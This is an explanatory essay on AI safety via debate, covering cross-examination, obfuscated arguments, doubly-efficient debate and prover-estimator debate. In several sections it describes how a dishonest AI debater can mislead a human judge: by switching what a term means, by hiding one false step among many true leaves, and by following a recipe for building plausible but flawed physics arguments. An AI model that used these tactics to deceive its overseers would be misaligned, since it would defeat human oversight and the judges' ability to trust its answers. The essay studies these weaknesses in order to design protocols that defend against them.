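**True claims with a misleading implication.** The inventor of the electricity box could say that it has powered a lamp and that its output has not fallen in an hour. Both statements may be true, but they do not show that the box will run forever. If the debaters could only dispute individual statements, the honest debater would have nothing false to object to. The 2019 rules therefore allowed objections to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano later added a question to every round about which answer to the larger question is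 better, given the answers in that round. The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and explain that a box with a large battery would pass the same test.

Under the later rules, the next dispute could be chosen at random from those the two debaters wanted to pursue. A dishonest debater could then repeat the same question whenever its choice came up, so that the debate never reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a score penalty for recursion. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next dispute. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose. If neither is, the debate ends.

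Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a debater loses 0.02 points for each choice. A debater who returns to the same question 25 times loses half the value of a win. The penalty also discourages some useful objections. An honest debater who thinks a further round has only a 1% chance of turning a loss into a win would expect to gain 0.01 points from it, which is less than the penalty. The debate then stops even though the dishonest argument contains an error.

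A penalty discourages repetition, but it may not stop a dishonest debater who can always find a new and convincing reply. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah suggested that debate simply requires assuming that dishonest debaters cannot always find such replies. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that these replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

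**Claims that are only probably true.** Debaters may have to answer a subquestion with a probability, and the logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano adopted penalises a debater for exaggerating it. But it can require a great deal of confidence from the judge. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. If the claim is true, the honest debater gains log₂(0.999/0.96), or about 0.06 bits, relative to the other. If it is false, the honest debater loses log₂(0.04/0.001), or about 5.3 bits. When the score depends on the judge's own estimate, the honest debater comes out ahead only if the judge considers the claim at least 98.9% likely:

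5.32 / (5.32 + 0.06) ≈ 0.989

Splitting a claim can turn one large disagreement into many small ones. For example, a debater who thinks each of 30 independent subclaims has a 98% chance of being true gives only a 55% chance that all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano met this problem when they wrote out honest arguments for some of the physics questions. In one of them, the largest disagreement over any leaf was about 100% against 96%. They wrote that the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

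**Answers that depend on each other.** Suppose a dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true, and that together they refute the honest debater's answer. The honest debater has other good reasons to believe the answer, so it knows that A and B cannot both be true, but not which is false. If the honest debater gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true.

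Barnes and Christiano fixed this by having both debaters answer each new question in a series on the assumption that the asker's previous answers were right. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is true. These answers match the honest debater's beliefs but do not reveal which of the two claims is false.

### When words change their meaning

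Recursion removes most of the context around a disputed claim, which makes it easier for a dishonest debater to change what the claim means. Barnes and colleagues found this in a debate about an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

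"Its displacement" could mean the volume of ice alone below the waterline. This increases when the air escapes, because the iceberg settles lower. But water fills some of the space that the air occupied, so the tub does not overflow. "Its displacement" could also mean the volume of ice and air together below the waterline. If this increased, the tub would overflow, but it does not increase.

The dishonest debater can switch to whichever meaning makes the disputed claim true. If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater says it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater accepts this and disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest debater says it meant the ice and the air. The argument works only if both claims are true in the same sense, which they never are. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone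 makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but in the trials this did not work reliably within 250 characters. The judge also could not rule against every ambiguous debater, because most short statements about unfamiliar concepts are ambiguous, including the honest debater's. Even "weight" had two reasonable meanings in the iceberg debate, because the surrounding air supports the iceberg very slightly. The rules let debaters number a phrase and refer back to it, which preserves the wording, but a debater can still change what the phrase means.

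### Questioning a saved copy of the opponent

The remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, with each question and reply limited to 200 characters. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot choose the meaning that would be most useful now. The questioning takes place outside the debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

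In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater disputes the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If it says both, the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and eventually show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat this method.

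A debater can put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and quote the most useful answer. If copies give a particular answer more than half the time, the chance that none of the ten gives it is less than 1 in 1,000. But this can also harm an honest debater whose copies sometimes make mistakes. If each copy has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten is about 40%.

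The human trials needed a substitute for saved copies of the debaters, because people can't be copied. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can restart the debate from the point where the opponent first used the disputed term. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep restarting.

Another version uses teams of two. A debater who suspects the opponent of changing a definition can call in the opponent's partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement. The partner answers the same question, and the challenger's own partner then has to guess which answer came from the person who had seen less of the debate. A correct guess wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a strong reason to challenge. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described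 it. Barnes and Christiano later proposed a simpler one, in which the partner just answers the questions. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

### What cross-examination adds in theory

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can handle every problem in PSPACE when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Debate cannot go further without a new rule, because a computer could try every possible debate using no more memory than one transcript takes up. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends the range to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long.

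The extra power comes from resolving ambiguity. Suppose a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses more memory than the judge can read. The dishonest debater claims a false result and gives a short description of the memory at the halfway point of the computation. If the judge could read all of that memory, the honest debater would find the half of the computation that contains an error, and the debaters would keep halving it until they reached a single wrong step.

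A short description leaves the dishonest debater free to change the details. The honest debater can still handle this in the first round, because the halfway state that follows from the start must differ in at least one bit from the halfway state that leads to the false result. The honest debater asks for that bit and disputes the half that the answer contradicts. But after two rounds, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be ambiguous. There can then be exponentially many ways to fill in the details, and the honest debater cannot find the faulty half with a practical number of questions.

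Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate. Suppose this copy favours one answer about each bit of memory at each step. Together, these answers describe a single complete computation. The honest debater knows where it contains an error and leads the debate to that step, so the judge has to read only the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater keeps to the copy's favoured answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater gives a different value for a bit, the honest debater asks the copy for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

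The proof assumes that each debater knows what the other would answer, because they are copies of each other. One reader doubted this, since each copy could spend its effort on understanding its own position. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained parameters, but acknowledged that the details were uncertain.

Shah also suggested using cross-examination in the dispute over the electricity box. A copy of the inventor that knew nothing about the debate would presumably agree that perpetual motion machines are impossible, and the sceptic could show this answer to the boss. bhauth asked why anyone would need a debate if people could recognise honest answers by their consistency. Shah replied that the penalty for inconsistency gives debaters a reason to become honest in training. bhauth answered that this would train debaters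 for both persuasion and consistency, and that it was unclear how much each inconsistency over a subclaim should count.

### Instability and forced draws

Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination might make training unstable. A debater benefits if its saved copies agree with each other but the opponent cannot predict what they will say. But the opponent is a copy too. They compared this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they cannot coordinate in secret. A team that always plays rock loses to a team that always plays paper, but if teammates each choose at random, they will make different moves two times out of three.

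The researchers thought that cross-examination, described as a formal game, had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that neither side would want to change. Debaters in training might then keep changing their strategies without settling on honesty. The theoretical gain in range does not rule this out, because training may never reach a strategy that wins when played perfectly.

They also worried that cross-examination could give dishonest debaters new ways to delay or confuse a debate until it ended in a draw. They had not established that such strategies existed, but they expected to find any that did in further trials and to change the rules to remove them.

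## Recognising an argument whose flaw neither side can find

Recursion and cross-examination help an honest debater much less when they know that the opponent's argument is flawed but not where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019 and called it the long computation problem. Under their rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore at least force a draw by offering an argument too long or confusing for either side to follow.

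In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in ordinary debates about physics could often deliberately make arguments whose flaw neither side could find. The two researchers said they had no fix for this. These obfuscated arguments have so many steps that a search is unlikely to reach the few bad ones. Both debaters can know that the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

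### The debate about two pipes

One early case came from a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any difference would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

The dishonest argument relied on Bernoulli's principle and did not mention friction. The principle says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, as long as the fluid stays at the same height and loses no energy. Applied to the pipes, it seemed to give one of them a higher pressure, which should make the water from that pipe squirt further. Barnes found each step believable and the conclusion impossible. Something in the argument had to be wrong, but the honest side could not say what.

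The same person played both sides, so the honest side had all the information the dishonest side had. It also had a good argument of its own, based on perpetual motion, which a judge might well have found simpler and more convincing than the one based on Bernoulli's principle. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on this, because the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and they doubted that this would work in subjects the judge does not understand.

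### How guessing loses the error

Barnes and colleagues also described a counting problem in which the honest debater may fail to locate an error. Suppose both debaters know that a large range contains 992 numbers of a certain kind, and the dishonest debater claims 1,000. They can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. Their estimates for the two halves are 500 and 490, which add up to ten less than the claim, so the dishonest debater adds five to each and claims 505 and 495. Both claims look five too high to the honest debater, who has the same estimates and has to guess which one to dispute.

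The dishonest debater does the same at every further split. The false total contains about eight errors, and each guess leaves about half of the remaining errors in the part the debaters set aside. After three guesses, about one error is left in the part still under debate. After ten, the debaters are arguing about one small range out of 1,024, and there is a less than 1% chance that the dishonest debater's count for it is wrong. This range is small enough to count exactly, but the count will probably support the dishonest debater.

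Guessing works even less well when the honest debater needs to find a single object. Suppose the question is whether any 100-digit string of zeros and ones passes a certain test. The honest debater has a good argument that one does, but doesn't know which. The dishonest debater claims that no string starting with 0 passes and that no string starting with 1 does, and the honest debater has to guess which claim is false. If exactly one string passes and the remaining strings are split this way at every digit, the honest debater has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching it.

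The dispute over RSA-2048 has the same difficulty, since both debaters know that the number has prime factors but neither knows what they are. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the largest number of this type publicly factored by September 2026 had 896 bits, and still places RSA-2048 beyond the reach of conventional computers. The dishonest debater denies that there are factors on either side of a number X, choosing X so that a factor seems equally likely to be above or below it.

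*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version with many intervals. If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no prime factor, at least 998 of the claims are true, because RSA-2048 has only two prime factors. The honest debater would have to search the intervals one by one, which recursion was supposed to make unnecessary.

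### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also gave a method that works for any false claim and uses only logic. Call the false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that neither side can check, for example that the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is even, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. F is false, so statement 2 is false if A is true. If A is false, statement 2 is true but statement 1 is false. Exactly one of the two statements is false, and only someone who knows whether A is true can say which.

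The dishonest debater then supports statement 1 with another uncheckable statement, B, and statement 2 with a third, C. This produces four leaves:

- 1a: If B is true, then A is true.
- 1b: If 1a is true, then A is true.
- 2a: If C is true, then statement 2 is true.
- 2b: If 2a is true, then statement 2 is true.

Leaves 1a and 1b together imply statement 1, and leaves 2a and 2b together imply statement 2. The argument therefore has no gaps, but one leaf is always false.

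| The facts | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1a |
| A is false, B is false | 1b |
| A is true, C is true | 2a |
| A is true, C is false | 2b |

If A, B and C each have an independent 50% chance of being true, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. The dishonest debater can keep splitting statements for as long as the rules allow. A true statement splits into two true ones and a false statement splits into one true and one false, so the number of leaves doubles at each level but only one is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves. An honest debater who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one, and has to admit that any particular leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true.

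### Building one about physics

A judge might notice that the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is irrelevant to the question, but in physics a dishonest debater can choose subclaims that look relevant. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater starts with the answer they have to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and have enough content to help support the answer if the judge accepts it.

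The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has a large supply of false but relevant assumptions, which makes a false answer easy to defend.

Barnes and Christiano wrote argument trees of this type for three questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree gives an honest and a dishonest answer to every subquestion. A tree has a flaw if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one, or if a set of dishonest answers does not support the answer above it. They knew no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every node (a question with its pair of answers). At the early branches, they could not tell which half contained the mistake. A reader pointed out that in the tree about the ball, the honest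 debater's probabilities matched those of someone who knew only that the final answer was wrong.

For comparison, they also wrote out parts of some honest arguments. Each already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. In these arguments, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. A tree for the "Three bergs" problem had more than 20 nodes but reached a leaf in only one branch. Its writer expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one of the nodes. To avoid this, the honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

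Obfuscated arguments do not depend on the structured rules. The team also saw them in free-text debates, but their effect there was less clear because dishonest debaters already had easier ways to cause confusion.

### What the judge sees

The honest debater in the RSA-2048 example supports the test for primes with a two-part proof. The first part proves a lemma, and the second shows that if the lemma holds, the test never wrongly reports that a number has factors. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these parts must contain a mistake, but that the proof is too long to say where. The honest debater says almost exactly the same thing about the claims that there are no factors above or below X.

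In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about how likely it is to contain a flaw. One says the chance is low enough to trust the conclusion, and the other says it is too high.

The judge learns very little from a few spot checks, because almost every step is correct even in the dishonest argument. Suppose the judge thinks an argument with 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false leaf. The judge checks 20 leaves at random and finds them all true. A sound argument would always pass this test and a flawed one would pass it 98% of the time, so the judge's confidence should rise only from 50% to 50.5%. To become 99% confident, the judge would have to check 1,014 leaves.

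The honest debater can escape this only by convincing the judge that the opponent could have pointed out a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano list three ways this can fail. The claim may be false, because the honest argument may be too large for anyone to search. It may be true without the honest debater knowing it. Or the honest debater may know it for a reason that is hard to present in a debate, such as an intuition from seeing many examples.

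### How much evidence there is

The evidence that dishonest debaters can do this reliably is thin. Barnes and Christiano thank ten people for taking part in the work, four of them contractors, so about a dozen people were involved. They show three dishonest trees but don't report how often such arguments win. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they had been studying, but they don't say how many questions that was.

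In 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the problem. They had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could become good at making them with practice. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince other people, but it made Barnes pessimistic about debate. The reader who asked about the ball on a string also asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the trees, and was told that the team had not tested this systematically.

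The small trials could also make the problem look less serious than it is. People may not be naturally good at inventing such arguments, as one of the researchers noted in reply to the same reader, while AI systems could learn to do it. The logic example, which doesn't depend on the trials, proves that an argument can hide a single false step as deeply as its maker likes. It doesn't establish whether the same is true of arguments that a careful judge would take seriously, because that depends on facts about people and AI systems.

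### What debaters with limited resources can establish

If the judge cannot tell honest complexity from dishonest complexity, only some arguments are safe to trust. Barnes and Christiano name arguments small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching at random, and arguments robust enough that the conclusion holds unless there are many flaws. Later protocols rely on this robustness.

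Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA, which is much smaller than PSPACE. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes down a proof of polynomial length. Arthur, who has only polynomial time but may toss coins to decide what to check, reads it and gives a verdict. MA is similar to NP, except that the checker may use chance. This means the debaters can establish only what they could have written out in full and had a checker go through.

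Debate can still be useful. AI debaters can produce and search arguments far too long for any person to read, so a judge could learn things from them that no person could check alone. But Barnes and Christiano expected that the arguments might have to be small compared with the computing power used in training.

They also believed that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes it with 90% confidence in steps a layperson can verify. The expert thinks with concepts the layperson lacks. An argument that avoids those concepts may be so long that even the expert could not find a mistake in it. The expert's trust in the concepts may also come from experience that no argument captures.

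The same problem arises without an opponent. In iterated amplification, a related method that Christiano proposed, an AI system answers a large question by splitting it into parts and passing these on, somewhat like a person who can consult copies of themselves. One of the researchers explained in the discussion of the 2020 post that this fails when some of the parts are questions the system cannot answer. Nobody can always tell a breakdown that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to a right answer without working through the whole tree of sub-questions.

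### Ways of telling the arguments apart

The simplest response is for the judge to distrust long arguments in which every step matters. This would probably work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater's proof is short. A reader asked why the judge could not verify every step on the honest side, and in this example nothing seems to prevent it. But in the physics debates the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps, so a judge who distrusted long arguments would have rejected them too.

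The judge could instead ask whether an argument reflects the debater's actual reasons for believing the answer. An obfuscated argument does not, because the debater invented it to support an answer it knew to be wrong. But an honest expert's argument may also differ greatly from how the expert reached the answer, because an expert who relied partly on instinct has to justify the instinct or replace it with steps the judge can follow.

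**Debating whether the argument is suspicious.** The reader who asked about the ball on a string suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument has a flaw that neither side can find. One of the researchers called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. An experienced physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to say why. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to someone who knows that energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Judges lack that sense in every debate where they really need help.

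*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a more objective test. If the dishonest debater says it can tell that an interval contains no factors, the honest debater can multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the opponent about the result. The honest debater knows the factors of this number, so it can expose a false answer. The test works only if the copy can't tell the invented problem from a real one and the honest debater can invent problems together with their solutions. Inventing a problem with its solution is easy for factoring but not possible for every hard problem. For example, in one type of puzzle, the solver has to find an input that makes a scrambling function produce a required result, and making up a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one.

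A reader objected that the copy could just say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against the debater only if the invented problem were about as hard as the disputed one, and that the researchers did not know how to make this idea precise. They were already working on a different protocol.

Another reader wondered whether obfuscated arguments might work only in circumstances that a judge could learn to recognise. Such arguments have to spread a small chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with factors, but it might be difficult in most subjects, where a liar would soon run into contradictions. The reply distinguished between weak and strong cases. In a weak case, such as choosing the best of many options, a debater who thinks for longer will often find a better answer, so the judge can give one side more computing time and see whether the verdict changes. In a strong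 case, such as factoring, extra time doesn't help until someone finds a factor. Nobody had shown that strong cases occur only in problems with some recognisable structure.

One of the researchers agreed that having both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate would work, and said this was close to how they would run debate in practice. But the method does not go beyond MA, and it makes the debate itself largely unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to check that many steps can have an AI model, trained to imitate a human judge, read both write-ups in full.

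For the physics questions, writing out the full argument looks feasible. If 30 nodes are less than half of an honest tree, the whole tree might have about 70, which a model could read in moments. But the model would also have to judge every node correctly. A checker that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would still reject at least one true claim in about half of honest arguments of that size.

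## Deciding who loses when neither side can find the flaw

A judge who cannot tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one still has to pick a winner when one debater has proposed an argument, the other has challenged it, and neither can point to a false step. Whether the proposer or the challenger wins such stalemates, debaters will learn in training to create them when it benefits them.

Researchers compare such rules by two guarantees. A rule is complete if a debater with a correct answer can win under it, and sound if an honest opponent can beat a debater with a wrong answer. Giving the win to the proposer protects completeness but weakens soundness, while giving it to the challenger does the reverse.

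### What the simple defaults reward

Suppose the proposer wins unless the challenger shows a flaw. If the challenger has to guess which one of the obfuscated argument's 1,024 leaves is false, a liar loses only one debate in 1,024. An honest proposer never loses, so telling the truth raises the chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that with q subclaims per round and d rounds, training needs about q^d debates on average to catch one lie.

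A heavier penalty for a proven lie does not help much. If a win earns 1 point, a penalty of more than 1,023 points would make this lie lose points on average, but the judge would still catch it only once in 1,024 training debates. And if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, honest proposers would receive the penalty about ten times as often as the judge catches a real lie.

Suppose instead that the challenger wins unless the proposer can show that the argument has no flaw. The proposer then gains nothing by obfuscating. But even when the answer is true, the challenger can win by claiming that such a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, without finding one. As a result, the judge accepts only answers whose support is short enough to check in full. Declaring a draw does not avoid favouring one side, because it helps whichever debater would otherwise have lost.

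### Writing out the whole argument

Another way to avoid the stalemate is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) have the proposer write out every step of the argument. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen et al. call this doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

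*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell an AI system to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear", so following the instructions could take a great many human judgments. The AI system instead predicts each judgment and records the prediction with the rest of its work. A challenger that can make the same predictions looks for one a person would disagree with, and a person checks only that one.

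If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. To train a model that drafts contracts, a person would need to read only a fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long it was.

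The method also works when people do not always give the same answer. The proposer then predicts the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters use a joint coin toss to draw an answer with that probability. If the challenger disputes the probability, the judge asks people the question several times and compares the results with the prediction.

Obfuscation fails here because the liar must expand every large claim. Someone who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors in some huge interval would have to write out the check of every candidate factor, which no computer could finish.

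But honest debaters have to write everything out too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that an AI system that produced a program would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This may be impossible in practice if the system relies on shortcuts it learned in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a case where the version that people can check is about as long as the model's entire training data.

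Recursion was supposed to avoid this work. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 more to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. With recursion, the proposer writes out the original 1,000 steps and then explains only the one in dispute, for a total of 2,000. An obfuscated argument removes this advantage, because the challenger may have to go through the explanations of all 1,000 steps.

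### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the error. The proposer, now called the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The challenger, now called the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the prover cannot do this reliably, so the estimator wins.

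At the start of the game, the prover answers a yes-or-no question and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A program draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and the prover gets a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
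2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking into account the answers drawn for the earlier ones. The program draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim with that probability.
3. The program works out from these draws whether the current claim would be true, using a rule that everyone has agreed on, such as "the claim is true if all its subclaims are".
4. The result counts as 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If the prover said that the estimate was too low, it gains the result minus the estimate. If it said too high, it gains the estimate minus the result. If it said about right, it gains nothing.
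5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim and its estimate.

In the last round, human judgment replaces the draws. A copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for the final claim, so the prover cannot tailor the evidence to how the debate went. The estimator's score is always the negative of the prover's, and the stakes rise each round, so the human verdict counts most.

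The scoring in step 4 checks whether an estimator's probability for a claim is consistent with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims.

### Four subclaims that must all hold

In a hypothetical debate, a claim is true only if all four of its subclaims are true, and a person rules on whichever subclaim the prover picks. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which.

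The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 3/4. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 3/4 is too low, it gains 1/4 when the subclaim is true and loses 3/4 when it is false. Its expected gain is:

(3/4 × 1/4) − (1/4 × 3/4) = 0

Saying that 3/4 is too high also gives an expected gain of 0.

The consistency check does not help the prover either. The estimator gives its probabilities in order, so it can allow for the fact that exactly one of the four subclaims is false. It gives the first subclaim a probability of 3/4. As long as the draws come out true, it gives the next three 2/3, 1/2 and 0. Once a draw comes out false, it gives the rest a probability of 1. The draws therefore always contain one false subclaim, so the main claim always comes out false, which matches the estimate of 0. If the subclaims were instead drawn independently with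 a probability of 3/4 each, all four would be true 32% of the time, which would contradict that estimate.

Now suppose that all four subclaims are true, the prover knows it, and the estimator gives the same numbers as before. The prover can pick any subclaim and say that the estimate is too low. The judge will confirm that the subclaim is true, so the prover gains 1/4 every time. The same estimates that eliminate the gain a dishonest prover hoped for therefore still let an honest prover gain, even though the judge doesn't know which of them is arguing.

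In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post announcing the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare the liar to a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. Under the protocol, a reviewer no longer has to find a bug and can instead give low probabilities to the claims that the code works. The programmer cannot show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

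### When the honest prover's gain disappears

The honest prover gained 1/4 because the estimator had to be wrong by that much about each subclaim to deny the main claim. With 1,000 subclaims that must all be true, a dishonest estimator can give each one a probability of 0.999 and still deny the main claim completely. The prover then gains only 0.001 by showing that a subclaim is true.

Completeness therefore requires stability. A stable argument is one whose conclusion rarely changes when each subclaim has only a small chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if its estimates always satisfy:

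error in the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim

The error is the difference between the estimated probability and the true value, which is 0 or 1. For a subclaim, the estimate is its probability averaged over the possible answers to the other subclaims. The inequality has to hold even if the estimator rates several subclaims as likely to fail together.

An argument with many parts can still be stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 60 studies are sound and favourable, and 40 of them are. At least 10 of these 40 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. To deny the conclusion outright, an estimator can say that exactly 10 of the 40 are wrong, with every set of 10 equally likely. Each of the 40 studies then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong. The estimator cannot deny the conclusion with smaller errors than this, so ρ is 4.

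| Argument | ρ | Honest prover's gain if the estimator denies the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 subclaims that must all be true | 4 | 1/4 |
| 1,000 subclaims that must all be true | 1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| 60 studies, 40 of them favourable, majority decides | 4 | 1/4 |
| 60 studies, 31 of them favourable, majority decides | 31 | 1/31 |

By this measure, an argument based on 60 studies, with a comfortable majority favourable, is as stable as one based on four subclaims that must all hold. It is much less stable if only 31 of the studies are favourable, because a single bad one could then overturn the conclusion.

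### Why a dishonest estimator loses

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round. In the drug debate, the starting reward is 1/16 of a point, the consistency check has a stake of 1/4, and the human verdict on a study has a stake of 1.

Suppose 40 studies are favourable, so the drug is effective, but the estimator states a probability of only 60%. This lie reduces the prover's expected starting reward from 1/16 to 0.6/16, so the estimator loses 0.025 fewer points. The estimator then has to say something about the studies.

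If the estimator tells the truth about the studies, the draws show an effective drug every time. The prover has said that 60% is too low, so it gains 1/4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.1. If the estimator instead sticks to 60%, it is wrong by 0.4 about the conclusion, so it must be wrong by at least 0.1 about some study. The prover picks that study and gains 0.1 when a person checks it. Being partly honest about the studies doesn't help, because any loss the estimator avoids in one round is added in the other. The estimator therefore loses at least 0.1 by lying, which is more than the 0.025 it avoids losing.

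This works only if the stakes rise. If every stake were 1, the same lie would make the estimator lose 0.4 fewer points at the start and only 0.1 more at the end.

### The error in the 2025 preprint

The first version of the proof, from June 2025, defined stability using only estimators whose error on each subclaim stayed small regardless of the answers to earlier subclaims. This definition missed one kind of dishonest estimator, which says "these are probably all true, but if one is false, others are too".

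Take a claim that is true if at least two of three subclaims are true, and suppose all three are. If an estimator gives each subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, two or more are false 2.8% of the time. The conclusion then looks more certain than any subclaim, and the argument counted as stable with a ρ of 1/2. But the estimator can instead assign a 15% chance to exactly two subclaims being false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim still has only a 10% chance of being false, but the conclusion now has a 15% chance.

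The July 2026 version corrects the mistake with the definition given above, under which ρ is 1.5 for this argument. The old definition required ρ to be below 1, so that errors would shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. Errors can therefore grow at every level, and the stakes have to rise fast enough to offset this growth.

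### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected proof of completeness shows that an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d rounds of splitting, regardless of the estimator's strategy or computing power. This requires the prover to have an argument that is ρ-stable at every level and to know the correct answer to every subclaim in it.

The soundness result says that for every prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward down to about:

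(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1)

A prover that answers 90% of questions correctly can therefore expect at most about 90% of the reward guaranteed to a fully honest one. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a prover that lies gains nothing by offering an unstable argument or subclaims nobody can answer.

If honest provers have no stable arguments for some subject, the method is of little use there, but it still does not reward lying. Developers can detect this case because the prover's average reward falls below a level they can calculate in advance.

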